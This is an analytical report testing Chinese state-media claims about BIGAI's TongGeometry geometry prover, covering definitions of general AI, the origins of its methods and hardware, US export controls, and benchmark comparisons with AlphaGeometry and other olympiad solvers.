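Yang's long article applies the term 通用人工智能 to TongGeometry only once, in the opening sentence. The term appears four other times. Two are in BIGAI's name, one is in the headline, where it refers to a field of research, and one is in Yixin Zhu's remark, where it refers to a future goal.

The system's name made that step easy. Readers who know that "Tong" stands for "general" will see the word in TongGeometry before they learn anything about the program. At the end of the article, Yang also places the system in a "Tong series" of 通用智能模型, "general intelligence models", a label that makes every system in the series sound general regardless of what it can do.

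BIGAI uses the prefix "Tong" as a brand name, so it doesn't show that TongGeometry is a general AI. BIGAI also uses it for an operating system (TongOS), a programming language (TongPL), a simulator (TongSim), a university class (TongClass) and a doctoral training scheme (TongProgram). The overview of the Tong family in BIGAI's 2026 brochure omits TongGeometry and describes Tong Tong as the first AGI prototype.

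The researchers' abstract does not support the label either. Zhang and colleagues do not mention general AI or AGI there, and the uses they foresee are in mathematical research and education.

A reporter at the science ministry's newspaper may also have chosen the broader label because the leadership had stated an interest in general AI since 2023. "A major leap in general AI" is a national story that interests far more people than a new record in plane geometry. But this is a guess, and the institute's vocabulary is enough to explain the wording.

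### TongGeometry against the definitions

Researchers have published many definitions of general AI, which differ mainly in whether they emphasise the range of tasks, the level of performance or the ability to learn new tasks.

Range is the simplest to check. One definition that Hannas and colleagues took from the literature in 2022 measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". TongGeometry works in one environment, plane geometry, where it poses problems and proves them. The 25 IMO contests from 2000 to 2024 had 150 problems, and the system's formal language can express 33 of them. The system could therefore attempt at most 22% of the problems in this one competition for school students, and only after a person had translated them.

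High performance doesn't make up for this. In their 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues define general AI as AI that equals or exceeds most human cognitive skills across a wide range of tasks. Their examples are understanding images and video, continual learning, planning, reasoning, transferring skills and creativity.

TongGeometry reasons well, and its value model gives it a limited kind of planning by favouring constructions that should shorten the rest of a proof. It is arguably creative too, because contest organisers in Beijing used one of its problems. But it reads formal code, not pictures, and the solving procedure does not update its models after each problem. Its developers have not reported that its skill in geometry carries over to anything else. It therefore has perhaps three of the six skills, all within one school subject.

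Definitions based on learning are the hardest for TongGeometry to meet. Hannas and colleagues quote a typical one, the ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can". For TongGeometry to learn number theory, people would have to design a new formal language, write new deduction rules, build a new generator, run another large search and train the models again, whereas a student who is good at geometry could learn it from a textbook in a few months.

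Song-Chun Zhu's own criteria provide a more sympathetic test. He told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself in a given situation, and make decisions driven by its own values instead of passively by data. TongGeometry fails the first outright. It comes closer on the second, because it turns a blank canvas into problems nobody asked for. But Zhu describes this ability as "seeing what needs to be done", as a helpful person does in a kitchen. TongGeometry always looks for the same thing, facts whose proofs need an extra construction.

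Readers of the paper could misunderstand the third criterion because TongGeometry has a component called a value model. In Zhu's framework, values are an agent's desires and goals. TongGeometry's value model estimates how many steps remain in a proof, and someone else chooses what to prove. The "aesthetic value" that Chi Zhang described to reporters is likewise a standard that the developers set.

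The claim is easiest to support under the definition in the *Economic Daily*. TongGeometry generates problems without step-by-step help, some of those problems are new, and its models learned from examples, so one could credit it with some autonomy, creativity and learning capability. Chi Zhang stressed similar qualities when he spoke of "autonomous creation". The remaining item on the newspaper's list is universality, which is what "general" refers to.

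### "The key to the development of AGI"

In the Xinhua text that China Daily carried, Yixin Zhu said that a path that avoids massive labelled data and "evolves through internal logic" is the key to developing AGI. He didn't say that TongGeometry was AGI. His claim is about a direction for research, and a narrow system can be good evidence for a broad method.

The argument for his view is roughly that human examples are scarce in many subjects, but a program may not need more of them to improve. In geometry, it can set its own exercises, check its own answers and train on the results. If other subjects allow this too, a machine could keep improving in all of them. TongGeometry shows that this works in geometry, since it learned to find useful constructions without any human proofs.

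"Evolves" is too strong a word for what happened. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the search produces the problems and the language models then learn from a sample of them. A system that evolved would use its improved models to find harder problems, train on those and repeat the cycle many times.

The larger difficulty is that geometry suits this method unusually well. A figure with ten points has a limited number of lines, angles and circles, so a rule engine can derive every fact its rules allow and then stop. In number theory, a program can start from the fact that *n* is even and deduce that *n* + 2 is even, then *n* + 4, and so on for ever, without reaching anything that a contest would set. To extend the method to number theory, the developers would need a way to choose which facts are worth deriving, and an equivalent of the missing point that turns a fact into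 a problem. Checking proofs is not the main obstacle, because programs can already check a formal proof in almost any branch of mathematics.

The most direct evidence for Yixin Zhu's claim would be a system that solved this for another subject. The IMO's other three subjects, algebra, number theory and combinatorics, would make good tests because past problems and human scores are public. The system would have to start from a few hundred human problems at most, as TongGeometry did, and do well on problems outside that set. A transfer experiment would take less work. Researchers could train one copy of a language model on TongGeometry's problems and give the same algebra test to that copy and to one without the extra training. If the first copy did clearly better, it would have learned something about reasoning that applies outside geometry.

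Neither experiment is among the results in the TongGeometry abstract. In its July 2026 brochure, BIGAI claims work in more than 20 industries and describes ten projects, including care for the elderly, lesson planning for teachers, electricity grids and listening for leaks in aluminium works. This suggests that the institute as a whole works on a broad range of problems, but none of the ten projects, as described, involves proving theorems or generating problems the way TongGeometry does.

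TongGeometry is also an awkward example for BIGAI's case against large language models. Song-Chun Zhu has argued that enlarging these models cannot lead to general AI, partly because they lack causal and mathematical reasoning. According to Hannas and colleagues, he compared China's progress with large language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. TongGeometry leaves the deductions to fixed rules, which fits his criticism. But Zhang and colleagues describe it in their abstract as "guided by fine-tuned large language models", and it solves far fewer problems without them. This result favours combining language models with rules over abandoning the models.

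It is also unclear whether this path is "the" key, as Yixin Zhu called it. Six months before he made the remark, general language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text, reached gold-medal scores on the full IMO paper. That doesn't make them AGI, but they covered all four subjects, compared with part of one for TongGeometry.

He also claimed that the system leads the way in "the autonomous discovery of scientific laws". A program can prove a theorem about a triangle from the axioms alone, but a scientific law has to agree with observations, and checking this may require someone to design an experiment. TongGeometry cannot measure anything outside its own diagrams, so its success in geometry is little evidence of how it would handle data that contradicted its rules.

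## The claim of independently developed core technology

Yang and Xinhua both called TongGeometry independently developed and praised it as domestic technology. The claim is largely right about who designed the system, because the team built its own rule engine and generated its own training problems. But the reasoning method comes from earlier work by Chinese mathematicians, some of it done in the United States, and the team trained and ran the system on American chips.

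### What the words mean in Chinese policy

Yang's term is 自主研发 (*zìzhǔ yánfā*). 研发 means "research and development", but 自主 has no settled English equivalent. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) discusses it as part of an official slogan, 自主创新, which some translators render as "independent innovation" and others as "indigenous innovation". "Independent" suggests that China should be able to manage without foreign technology, while "indigenous" suggests only that Chinese organisations should do more of the valuable work themselves, possibly using imported knowledge. The slogan has also spread well beyond government, and according to DigiChina, one company applied it to a ten-year warranty on consumer electronics.

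"Core technology" has a narrower meaning in Chinese policy. Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy*, trace the term's prominence to a 2006 government plan, where it meant a few fundamental technologies that China had not mastered and could not buy abroad. The current term is "key core technologies" (关键核心技术). According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies*, party leaders mostly use it for things Chinese firms cannot make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise. A leader who applies the term to a product is urging officials and engineers to produce it "with Chinese resources alone".

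Xi Jinping applied this vocabulary to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for self-reliance and for "mastering core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software". He also wanted China's AI hardware and software to be 自主可控, "autonomously controllable", which in practice means no foreign government or supplier can cut off access to them.

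The TongGeometry reports appeared while this theme was especially prominent. In October 2025, the party's proposal for the 2026–2030 plan made technological self-reliance a major national goal, for the first time in at least a decade according to the South China Morning Post. Weeks after the TongGeometry coverage, Xi visited an information technology park in Beijing and again called self-reliance "key", according to People's Daily Online's *Xi's commitment to the people* (2026). The finished plan followed in March 2026 and calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

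In 2018 Yang's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, published a list of 35 technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers. Naughton and colleagues call it the most complete public list of its kind. Lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips, came first, and chip manufacturing second. After publishing that list, the newspaper would naturally welcome a story about a technology China could make itself.

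A geometry prover would have looked odd on that list, though, because no foreign government could stop China from having one. AI is a key core technology, but Naughton and colleagues group it with the disruptive fields where China hopes to lead, not with the bottlenecks. The bottleneck most relevant to TongGeometry is the supply of the chips it runs on.

"Independently developed" could therefore mean that the team designed the system itself, or that the system contains no foreign parts. Scientists would also ask whether other people can reproduce the result without relying on the team.

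### "Self-developed logic cores"

The Xinhua text on China Daily's site begins by calling the system a milestone in "the self-developed logic cores for automated reasoning". An English reader could easily think that the team had built a chip, because processors have cores and chip designers use "logic core" for a reusable block of circuitry.

The Chinese is clearer. Yang wrote that the team had achieved 关键技术自研 ("self-development of key technology") in 自动化推理的逻辑核心领域 ("the logical core area of automated reasoning"). "Core" describes the field of research, while the technology developed is called "key". Xinhua's translator seems to have combined the two phrases. Yang's clause contains all six characters of the official term for key core technologies, but not as a single phrase, and he may not have intended the resemblance.

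A closer translation of 国产原创技术 is "original domestic technology". 国产 is the everyday label for goods made in China, such as cars and phones, and it also appears in the headline of Yang's short article. Right after this praise in his long article, Yang writes that TongGeometry needs only one consumer graphics card, "such as the RTX 4090", which is American. Xinhua kept the praise and the mention of a single card but left out the card's name.

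### Where the parts come from

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Rule engine as built, canonical ordering, symmetry map | The team |
| 6.7 billion generated problems | The team's search, guided by 196 past olympiad problems |
| Deductive database and full angles | Chou, Gao and Zhang, working in China and the US |
| Base language model | DeepSeek, China |
| Pairing of a policy model with a value model | DeepMind's game-playing programs |
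| Cards for training | Nvidia A800, US |
| Card and processor for solving | Nvidia RTX 4090 and Intel Core i9, US |

The rule engine is the best evidence for the team's claim. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaGeometry's engine also starts from a deductive database and adds algebraic rules for equations between angles or lengths. TongGeometry's engine has no algebraic part. It still solved 18 of the 30 IMO problems without a language model, compared with 14 for AlphaGeometry's engine, and 101 of the team's own 225 problems, compared with 74. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "redesigning and optimizing" the inherited method. Because TongGeometry's engine has the same starting point and fewer tools, its better score has to come from the choice of rules or from how the program stores and matches facts, both of which are the team's work.

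The team also designed its own canonical ordering and symmetry map for this system, although programmers have long used standard forms to keep a search from visiting the same position twice.

### From Wu Wen-tsun to the deductive database

The method behind the engine has mostly Chinese origins. In the late 1970s Wu Wen-tsun, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, found a way to prove geometry theorems by algebra. The program writes the assumptions and the conclusion as polynomial equations in the points' coordinates, then divides the conclusion by the assumptions. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line.

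Wu's method can prove, for example, that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. If the ends of the diameter are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), a third point (x, y) lies on the circle when x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines from it to the ends are perpendicular when (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which expands to the same equation. Dividing one polynomial by the other therefore leaves a remainder of zero, which proves the theorem, though a student would learn little about circles from the proof. Zhang and colleagues make the same complaint about Wu's method in general, and add that it needs too much time and memory.

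Shang-Ching Chou took the method to the United States, where he wrote his 1984 thesis at the University of Texas at Austin on proving geometry theorems with Wu's algorithm. Later, at Wichita State University in Kansas, he worked with Xiao-Shan Gao, a former student of Wu's, and Jing-Zhong Zhang, another Chinese mathematician. In the 1990s the three turned to proofs that people could read, and TongGeometry still uses two of their ideas.

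One is the full angle, which they used for automated proofs in a 1996 paper. Suppose A, B, C and D lie on a circle, with C and D on opposite sides of the line AB. If the angle ACB is 50 degrees, then ADB is 130. If C and D were on the same side, the two angles would be equal. A program that uses ordinary angles needs a rule for each case and has to inspect the diagram to choose between them. A full angle is the anticlockwise turn that carries one line onto another, ignoring multiples of 180 degrees. In both cases, turning the line CA onto CB takes 50 degrees, and so does turning DA onto DB, so the program needs only one rule.

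The other is the deductive database itself, published in 2000. Its main difficulty was size. If six points lie on one circle, a naive program would store 15 separate facts, one for each set of four points. Chou, Gao and Zhang stored one circle with six points on it. They reported that this kind of structure made the database about a thousand times smaller. They tested the program on 160 figures, and it found most of the well-known properties and some that were possibly new.

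TongGeometry's basic method of reasoning isn't original to the team, and the work behind it moved between China and the United States more than once. The same is true of Google's AlphaGeometry. Chinese reporters looking for a story about national influence could have pointed out that Google's program also relies on a method devised by Chinese mathematicians.

### The language models and the search

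The policy and value models started as DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct, a small code-writing model that the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in 2023. A code model is a sensible choice because TongGeometry's formal language looks more like a program than like English. DeepSeek's model is domestic technology in the everyday sense, but the TongGeometry team downloaded it rather than building it. DeepSeek trained its coding models on Nvidia cards, using a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

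The way the models guide the search draws on earlier work outside geometry. When they explain the value model, Zhang and colleagues cite three DeepMind papers on AlphaGo and its successors, and write that the success of those programs inspired researchers to try the same approach in theorem proving. Meta's HyperTree system, which they also cite, had applied it there by 2022. Adapting the idea to geometry still took work, since the team had to produce training examples that recorded how many steps remained in a proof. The state reports presented TongGeometry as home-grown technology that had overtaken DeepMind, but part of its search follows a design that DeepMind made famous.

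### American chips and the export rules

The claim fails most clearly on hardware. The team trained its models on eight Nvidia A800 cards and solved the olympiad problems with an Nvidia RTX 4090 and an Intel processor. Nvidia is an American company, although TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips for both Nvidia cards.

Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market because of American export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, whose links carried 600 gigabytes a second, was over the limit. The A800 has the same computing power, but its links carry 400 gigabytes a second. The slower links are a minor handicap for a job on eight cards, since link speed matters most when thousands of chips work together.

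A year later the government closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test. The new rules multiply a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the main threshold at 4,800. Both the A800 and the RTX 4090 were over it. The A800 can do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and the RTX 4090 can do about 330 trillion, which gives 5,280.

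The rules treated the two cards differently because the A800 is for data centres and the RTX 4090 is for gamers. Exporters needed a licence to sell the A800 to China. They could sell the RTX 4090 there under an exception if they notified the US authorities in advance. Nvidia chose instead to sell China a slightly weaker version, the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores. So the "consumer-grade" card in the state reports was powerful enough for the US to restrict its export. The Intel processor is an ordinary desktop part and was well below the limit.

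None of this suggests the team broke any rules. In December 2024, Zhang and colleagues described a two-year collaboration, so the project began at about the time the A800 went on sale, nearly a year before selling it to China required a licence. The export controls did not require Chinese laboratories to stop using cards they already had.

High-end chips show why "independently developed" cannot mean free of foreign parts. They were the first example of a core technology in Xi's 2025 speech. In September 2026, eight months after the coverage, Xinhua acknowledged in *China's sci-tech self-reliance matters at home and beyond* (2026) that China still relied on imports for advanced semiconductors.

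In the team's defense, a system this small may not need American chips at all. A model with 1.3 billion parameters takes up about 2.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so two of them would fill less than a quarter of the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. A weaker Chinese card could probably run them too, though more slowly, and the rule engine needs only ordinary processors. If BIGAI reran the 30 problems on Chinese hardware and published the times, it would have good evidence of a kind of independence that its largest competitors' systems can't easily match.

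### Foreign advice and state money

Neither state report mentions Patrik Bak and Evan Chen, the two people outside China whom Zhang and colleagues thank by name in the preprint. They helped with the choice of problems and are not credited with the software, so it would be unfair to say that they built part of the system. But Yang and Xinhua put most weight on TongGeometry's ability to create olympiad-quality problems, which is the part the team took foreign advice on.

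The funding, by contrast, was entirely Chinese. All eight authors had support from a National Science and Technology Major Project, part of a state programme for priority research. BIGAI funded seven of them, and the National Natural Science Foundation, the government's main fund for basic research, supported two. Naughton and colleagues also name Peking University as an example of the elite institutions the government wants to enlist in its technology drive. The result was therefore a return on public investment, which gave the state press another reason to describe it in the language of self-reliance. Ministers have kept using that language. In July 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for nationwide resources to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

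### Whether others can reproduce it

Outside researchers would need at least the rule engine, the two trained models and the formal versions of the test problems to repeat TongGeometry's results. There is little sign that the team has released them. The preprint has no statement on code or data availability, and BIGAI's page for the journal article by Zhang and colleagues has an abstract but no download link. This is weak evidence, since a release could be elsewhere or available on request. But Duan and colleagues, who work on the same problem and had good reason to look, reported in December 2025 that the technical details were still unavailable.

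Google DeepMind has been more open. It published AlphaGeometry's code and trained model in January 2024, and Chervonyi and colleagues link to public code for AlphaGeometry 2. This helped the TongGeometry team test AlphaGeometry on their own 225 problems. Zhang and colleagues translated the problems into AlphaGeometry's language and reported that it solved 102 of them. Google's researchers could not test TongGeometry the same way without its code.

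The closest thing to a reproduction of TongGeometry comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a geometry system, Seed-Geometry, that "builds on the success of TongGeometry" and uses much the same method. Its developers collected statistics from more than 20 years of olympiad problems, searched for facts that need auxiliary constructions, and trained a language model on the 230 million problems they found. They also rewrote the original Python rule engine in C++, a faster programming language, making it roughly a hundred times quicker. Seed-Geometry solved most IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which shows that the general approach works in a second laboratory.

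The ByteDance team's work did not confirm every part of the design. The team also trained a value model but left it out after finding that its errors could make an extensive search worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gain Zhang and colleagues measured, because an engine a hundred times faster can check every candidate.

It is also uncertain whether the two teams were separate. *Seed-Prover* lists a Chi Zhang among its contributors, the same name as TongGeometry's first author. The name is common, but the ByteDance team also compares its engine's speed with that of TongGeometry's Python code, which suggests that the team had the original program or a close copy. If one person worked on both systems, Seed-Geometry is better described as a successor to TongGeometry than as an independent check on it.

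The team could settle much of this without releasing its software. A mathematician can check TongGeometry's written proofs without running the program or trusting its developers, but the preprint includes proofs of only one IMO problem. The remaining proofs and the formal statements the system received would fit in a modest appendix.

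## The claim that it beat US rivals

TongGeometry beat Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and two general language models from OpenAI in tests that its own developers ran in 2024. By January 2026, when newspapers reported the win, Google DeepMind had a newer geometry program that matched TongGeometry's perfect score on the main test. General language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also reached gold-medal level on a whole olympiad paper. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on the rival and the date.

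### The three systems in the comparison

The preprint by Zhang and colleagues compares TongGeometry with three other systems on both test sets.

| System | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Both received the problems in their original wording, while the two geometry programs received formal translations. Every system had 90 minutes per problem. The language models' proofs often contained faulty logic and made-up intermediate results.

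The models' few successes on the larger set reflect generous marking. When asked to prove a known theorem, such as the theorem that three centres of a triangle lie on a single line (the Euler line), the models often assumed it was true and applied it. Zhang and colleagues counted such answers as correct.

Chervonyi and colleagues at Google found much the same. OpenAI's o1 and one of Google's own Gemini reasoning models both scored zero on the team's set of 50 IMO geometry problems. General language models were therefore poor at olympiad geometry around the end of 2024, and TongGeometry was far ahead of them.

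The two OpenAI models also help explain why Chik used the plural in "US competitors". The third competitor is harder to assign to a country, because Google is American but Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

TongGeometry's win over AlphaGeometry is most convincing on IMO-AG-30, because AlphaGeometry's developers built that set from problems their own program could take as input. The gap may be one problem wider than the table shows, since Duan and colleagues found a faulty proof and credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25.

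TongGeometry had an advantage on MO-TG-225, since its developers chose and translated the problems. AlphaGeometry's rule engine alone solved 74 of the 225, and its language model added 28 of the remaining 151, or 19%. On IMO-AG-30, the same model added 11 of the remaining 16, or 69%. TongGeometry's models solved about two thirds of the MO-TG-225 problems that their own engine could not. AlphaGeometry's drop may be partly due to harder problems, and TongGeometry's success may be partly due to training data matched to the pool the test came from.

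Translating the problems into AlphaGeometry's language could also have affected the result. That language describes a figure only through its points, so a circle through A, B and C may come with its centre as an extra named point, which changes the figure the program starts from. When Duan and colleagues compared their solver with AlphaGeometry, they added such centres to their solver's versions of the problems to keep the test fair.

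Whether a system can attempt a problem can depend on how someone translates it, as Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO shows. Chervonyi and colleagues give it as an example of a problem that the original AlphaGeometry language cannot express, because it involves a sum of angles. But TongGeometry's team restated the problem in terms of equal directed angles, which that language can express, so the same rewriting might have let AlphaGeometry attempt it. People usually translate better into a language they designed themselves, though nothing suggests that the TongGeometry team translated unfairly.

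The same caution applies to AlphaGeometry's score of three on the ten contest proposals, since TongGeometry's developers ran that test too.

### Three claims to be first past the gold medallists

Three groups each announced that their AI was the first to outperform an IMO gold medallist in geometry: Sinha and colleagues in April 2024, Zhang and colleagues in December 2024, and Chervonyi and colleagues in February 2025.

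Sinha and colleagues, working in Hyderabad, Tübingen and Cambridge, suspected that Wu's method could solve more than the ten of 30 problems that AlphaGeometry's developers had reported. They translated the problems by hand for JGEX, an existing geometry program that includes the method. JGEX could express 26 of the problems and proved 15. Fourteen of the proofs took less than five seconds each on a laptop, and the other took three minutes. On the other 11 problems it could express, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

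Two of the 15 were problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, Problem 3 from 2021 and the second half of Problem 1 from 2008. Running both programs until either finds a proof therefore solves 27 problems, compared with the gold medallists' average of 25.9. Without AlphaGeometry's faulty proof, the total is still at least 26.

This is a crude way to build a solver, but it doesn't require knowing in advance which program will succeed, so anyone with both could have obtained the same score.

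Zhang and colleagues left this combination out of their results table. They also gave Wu's method a score of 10, although Sinha and colleagues had raised it to 15 eight months earlier. The claim to be "first to surpass" was accurate only among single systems. But TongGeometry beat the medallists by about four problems, while the combination beat them by about one.

The third claim is based on a broader test. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems that Chervonyi and colleagues made from all IMO geometry between 2000 and 2024, while gold medallists average 40.9. Of the three results, this one comes closest to what most readers would take "beating gold medallists at IMO geometry" to mean, although the lead is only about one problem.

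### A newer program from Google DeepMind

AlphaGeometry 2 was in use before the TongGeometry preprint appeared. In July 2024 it was part of the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at that year's IMO. The TongGeometry preprint later used the geometry problem from that contest, Problem 4, as its main example.

The full AlphaGeometry 2 paper followed in February 2025, thirteen months after the original AlphaGeometry's debut, and its results table includes TongGeometry. AlphaGeometry 2 and TongGeometry tied on IMO-AG-30, each solving all 30 problems. On the set of 50, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 and the original AlphaGeometry solved 27, but the table has no score for TongGeometry.

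A test can't measure differences in strength between systems that get a perfect score. AlphaGeometry 2 is probably stronger on the full range of IMO geometry, because it solved 84% of the problems, while TongGeometry's language can express only about 77% of them.

AlphaGeometry 2 improved on its predecessor partly by accepting that two names can refer to one point. Suppose lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. A direct proof may be hard, but there is a way round it:

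1. Draw a new point Y where line *a* meets the circle.
2. Prove that Y also lies on line *b*.
3. Two different lines can meet only once, so X and Y are the same point.
4. Y lies on the circle by construction, so X does too.

The original AlphaGeometry required all points to be different, so it could not use this argument. The new version also runs several searches at once, some wide and shallow, others narrow and deep. When an attempt fails, the program saves any facts it has proved about the original figure, and the other searches can use them. In the original program's setup, without these additions to the search, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 28 of the 30 problems and 38 of the 50.

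TongGeometry is ahead in one part of the table. With the language models switched off, its rule engine solves 18 of the 30 problems and AlphaGeometry 2's solves 15. This was the best evidence a Chinese reporter could have cited for a win over Google's current program, and it came from Google's own paper. But the comparison covers only one component, and the 18 is the figure TongGeometry's developers had reported.

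### Ordinary language at the 2025 olympiad

Chervonyi and colleagues had already begun to rely less on a special language. They showed Gemini, Google's general language model, several dozen problems translated into AlphaGeometry 2's formal language and asked it to translate others. It successfully translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express. They also found that training a model on geometry in natural language gave results similar to training it in the formal language. Their models could write complete proofs as well as suggest single constructions.

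Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini had scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 IMO, working from the official problem statements without translation and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems for its systems, which then needed two to three days of computation. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the score and said that graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow.

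OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model took two exam sessions under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. According to the article, OpenAI also said that the model was not built for the IMO and used only general-purpose techniques.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. Problem 2 was the geometry problem, so each model had proved an olympiad geometry result in ordinary language. Willison also noted that neither had used any tools, which rules out help from a deductive database. OpenAI's o1-preview, only ten months older, had failed on all 30 IMO problems in the TongGeometry team's tests.

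TongGeometry solved the same Problem 2, using only its rules. One problem is not enough to show which system is better at geometry, and these general models had no published score on the 30-problem set. But they were given the question in the same form as the contestants, and they also solved four problems of kinds TongGeometry cannot attempt.

The Mainstream's phrase "leading American models" was wrong for January 2026. TongGeometry's developers had compared it with models from 2024, and by January 2026 the leading American models were the successors of the two that had earned gold-level scores in summer 2025.

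### Two more solvers before the news reports

InternGeometry, a Chinese system from a team led by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had also overtaken AlphaGeometry 2 by the time the TongGeometry story appeared. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry 2 and 43 for ByteDance's Seed-Geometry.

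InternGeometry combines a general language model with a rule engine, but gives the model more to do than TongGeometry does. The model works through the problem in ordinary language, then sends the engine a formal instruction, which can be a new construction or a smaller claim to prove. It uses the engine's feedback on what worked to plan its next step. It can take 200 steps on one problem, with a condensed record of earlier attempts to keep it from repeating itself. When Zhao and colleagues stopped it from proposing smaller claims, its results became much worse.

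The model was trained on only about 13,000 geometry examples, though it had already learned from much other material. About 7,000 of the examples taught it to work with the engine, and the rest were new problems that got harder as the model improved.

Zhao and colleagues set the difficulty by looking for problems on which the model's results varied most. If the model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the average distance between a result and *p* is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.18 when the model succeeds nine times out of ten and peaks at 0.5 when it succeeds half the time. The model learns most from problems at that level because training can compare successful attempts with failed ones. Training only on very hard problems worked badly because the model rarely solved any.

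The lead over AlphaGeometry 2 is small, and the score counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. This rule is reasonable when an engine checks every proof, because a user can tell which attempt to keep. InternGeometry solved every problem that AlphaGeometry 2 did, plus Problem 6 from 2018 and from 2023. All three systems failed on the same five problems. Zhao and colleagues explain that most of the problems InternGeometry missed involve calculations outside pure geometric proof. AlphaGeometry 2 solved every problem in IMO-AG-30, so InternGeometry would presumably have a perfect score there too.

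HAGeo, the solver without a neural network, dates from the same month. Duan and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Their preliminary experiment is more damaging to the headline about US rivals, because a fast rule engine that added points at random solved 25 problems, the same as AlphaGeometry's published score.

In January 2024, AlphaGeometry's score of 25 looked like strong evidence for neural networks, because its developers had solved only 18 problems when they added points by hand-written rules instead. But those rules were rigid, for example adding a particular midpoint whenever two others were present. With a faster engine and more varied guesses, much of the neural network's advantage disappeared. TongGeometry's score of 30 is still well above what random guessing achieved, but the American score it beat was easier to reach than it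 had seemed.

### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, AI models earned full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, were the first to announce perfect scores, according to the Agence France-Presse report in GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention during the test.

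American models did equally well. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, and to Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All four scored 42 out of 42.

These scores include olympiad geometry. Problem 2 in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026) gives a triangle, the midpoints of two sides, and two points inside the triangle that must meet several conditions, and asks for a proof involving the centre of a circle. Such conditions are awkward to translate for TongGeometry, but a general language model can read them directly.

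General models now solve olympiad geometry without a special language or a person to translate the problems into it. TongGeometry is still useful because it runs on a desktop computer, shows the rule behind every step and can produce new problems in bulk. But TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry are no longer the best AI systems for solving IMO geometry problems.

### The claim in December 2024

The developers had good reasons to compare their system with the original AlphaGeometry, which was the standard other researchers used when the preprint was posted. AlphaGeometry 2 had already taken part in an olympiad, but its detailed paper didn't come out until two months after the preprint. The journal published the work in January 2026, and the developers can't be blamed for progress their competitors made during peer review.

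TongGeometry beat AlphaGeometry by 30 problems to 25, and in December 2024 it had the highest published score on IMO-AG-30. It also beat the two OpenAI models that its developers tested. It held the record alone for less than two months, until Chervonyi and colleagues published an equal score. On the available evidence, it has never beaten AlphaGeometry 2 as a complete system.

The wording in the journal and the newspapers was out of date. The journal abstract still says that TongGeometry surpasses the existing state of the art, without giving a date, although the authors had added a problem from July 2025 to the article. Yang wrote in the present tense about the top international level, "represented by DeepMind". That description might have been fair in December 2024, but by January 2026 it no longer fit Google DeepMind's best geometry program, and still less its best system for mathematics.

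### Why countries make poor contestants

The record for these problems has moved between groups that are hard to sort by nation.

| Date | System | Developers | IMO-AG-30 | 50 IMO problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AlphaGeometry | Google DeepMind and New York University | 25 | 27 |
| April 2024 | AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Universities in India, Germany and Britain | 27 | Not reported |
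| December 2024 | TongGeometry | BIGAI and Peking University | 30 | Not reported |
| February 2025 | AlphaGeometry 2 | Google DeepMind | 30 | 42 |
| July 2025 | Seed-Geometry | ByteDance | Not reported | 43 |
| December 2025 | HAGeo | ETH Zurich, Microsoft and UCLA | 28 | Not reported |
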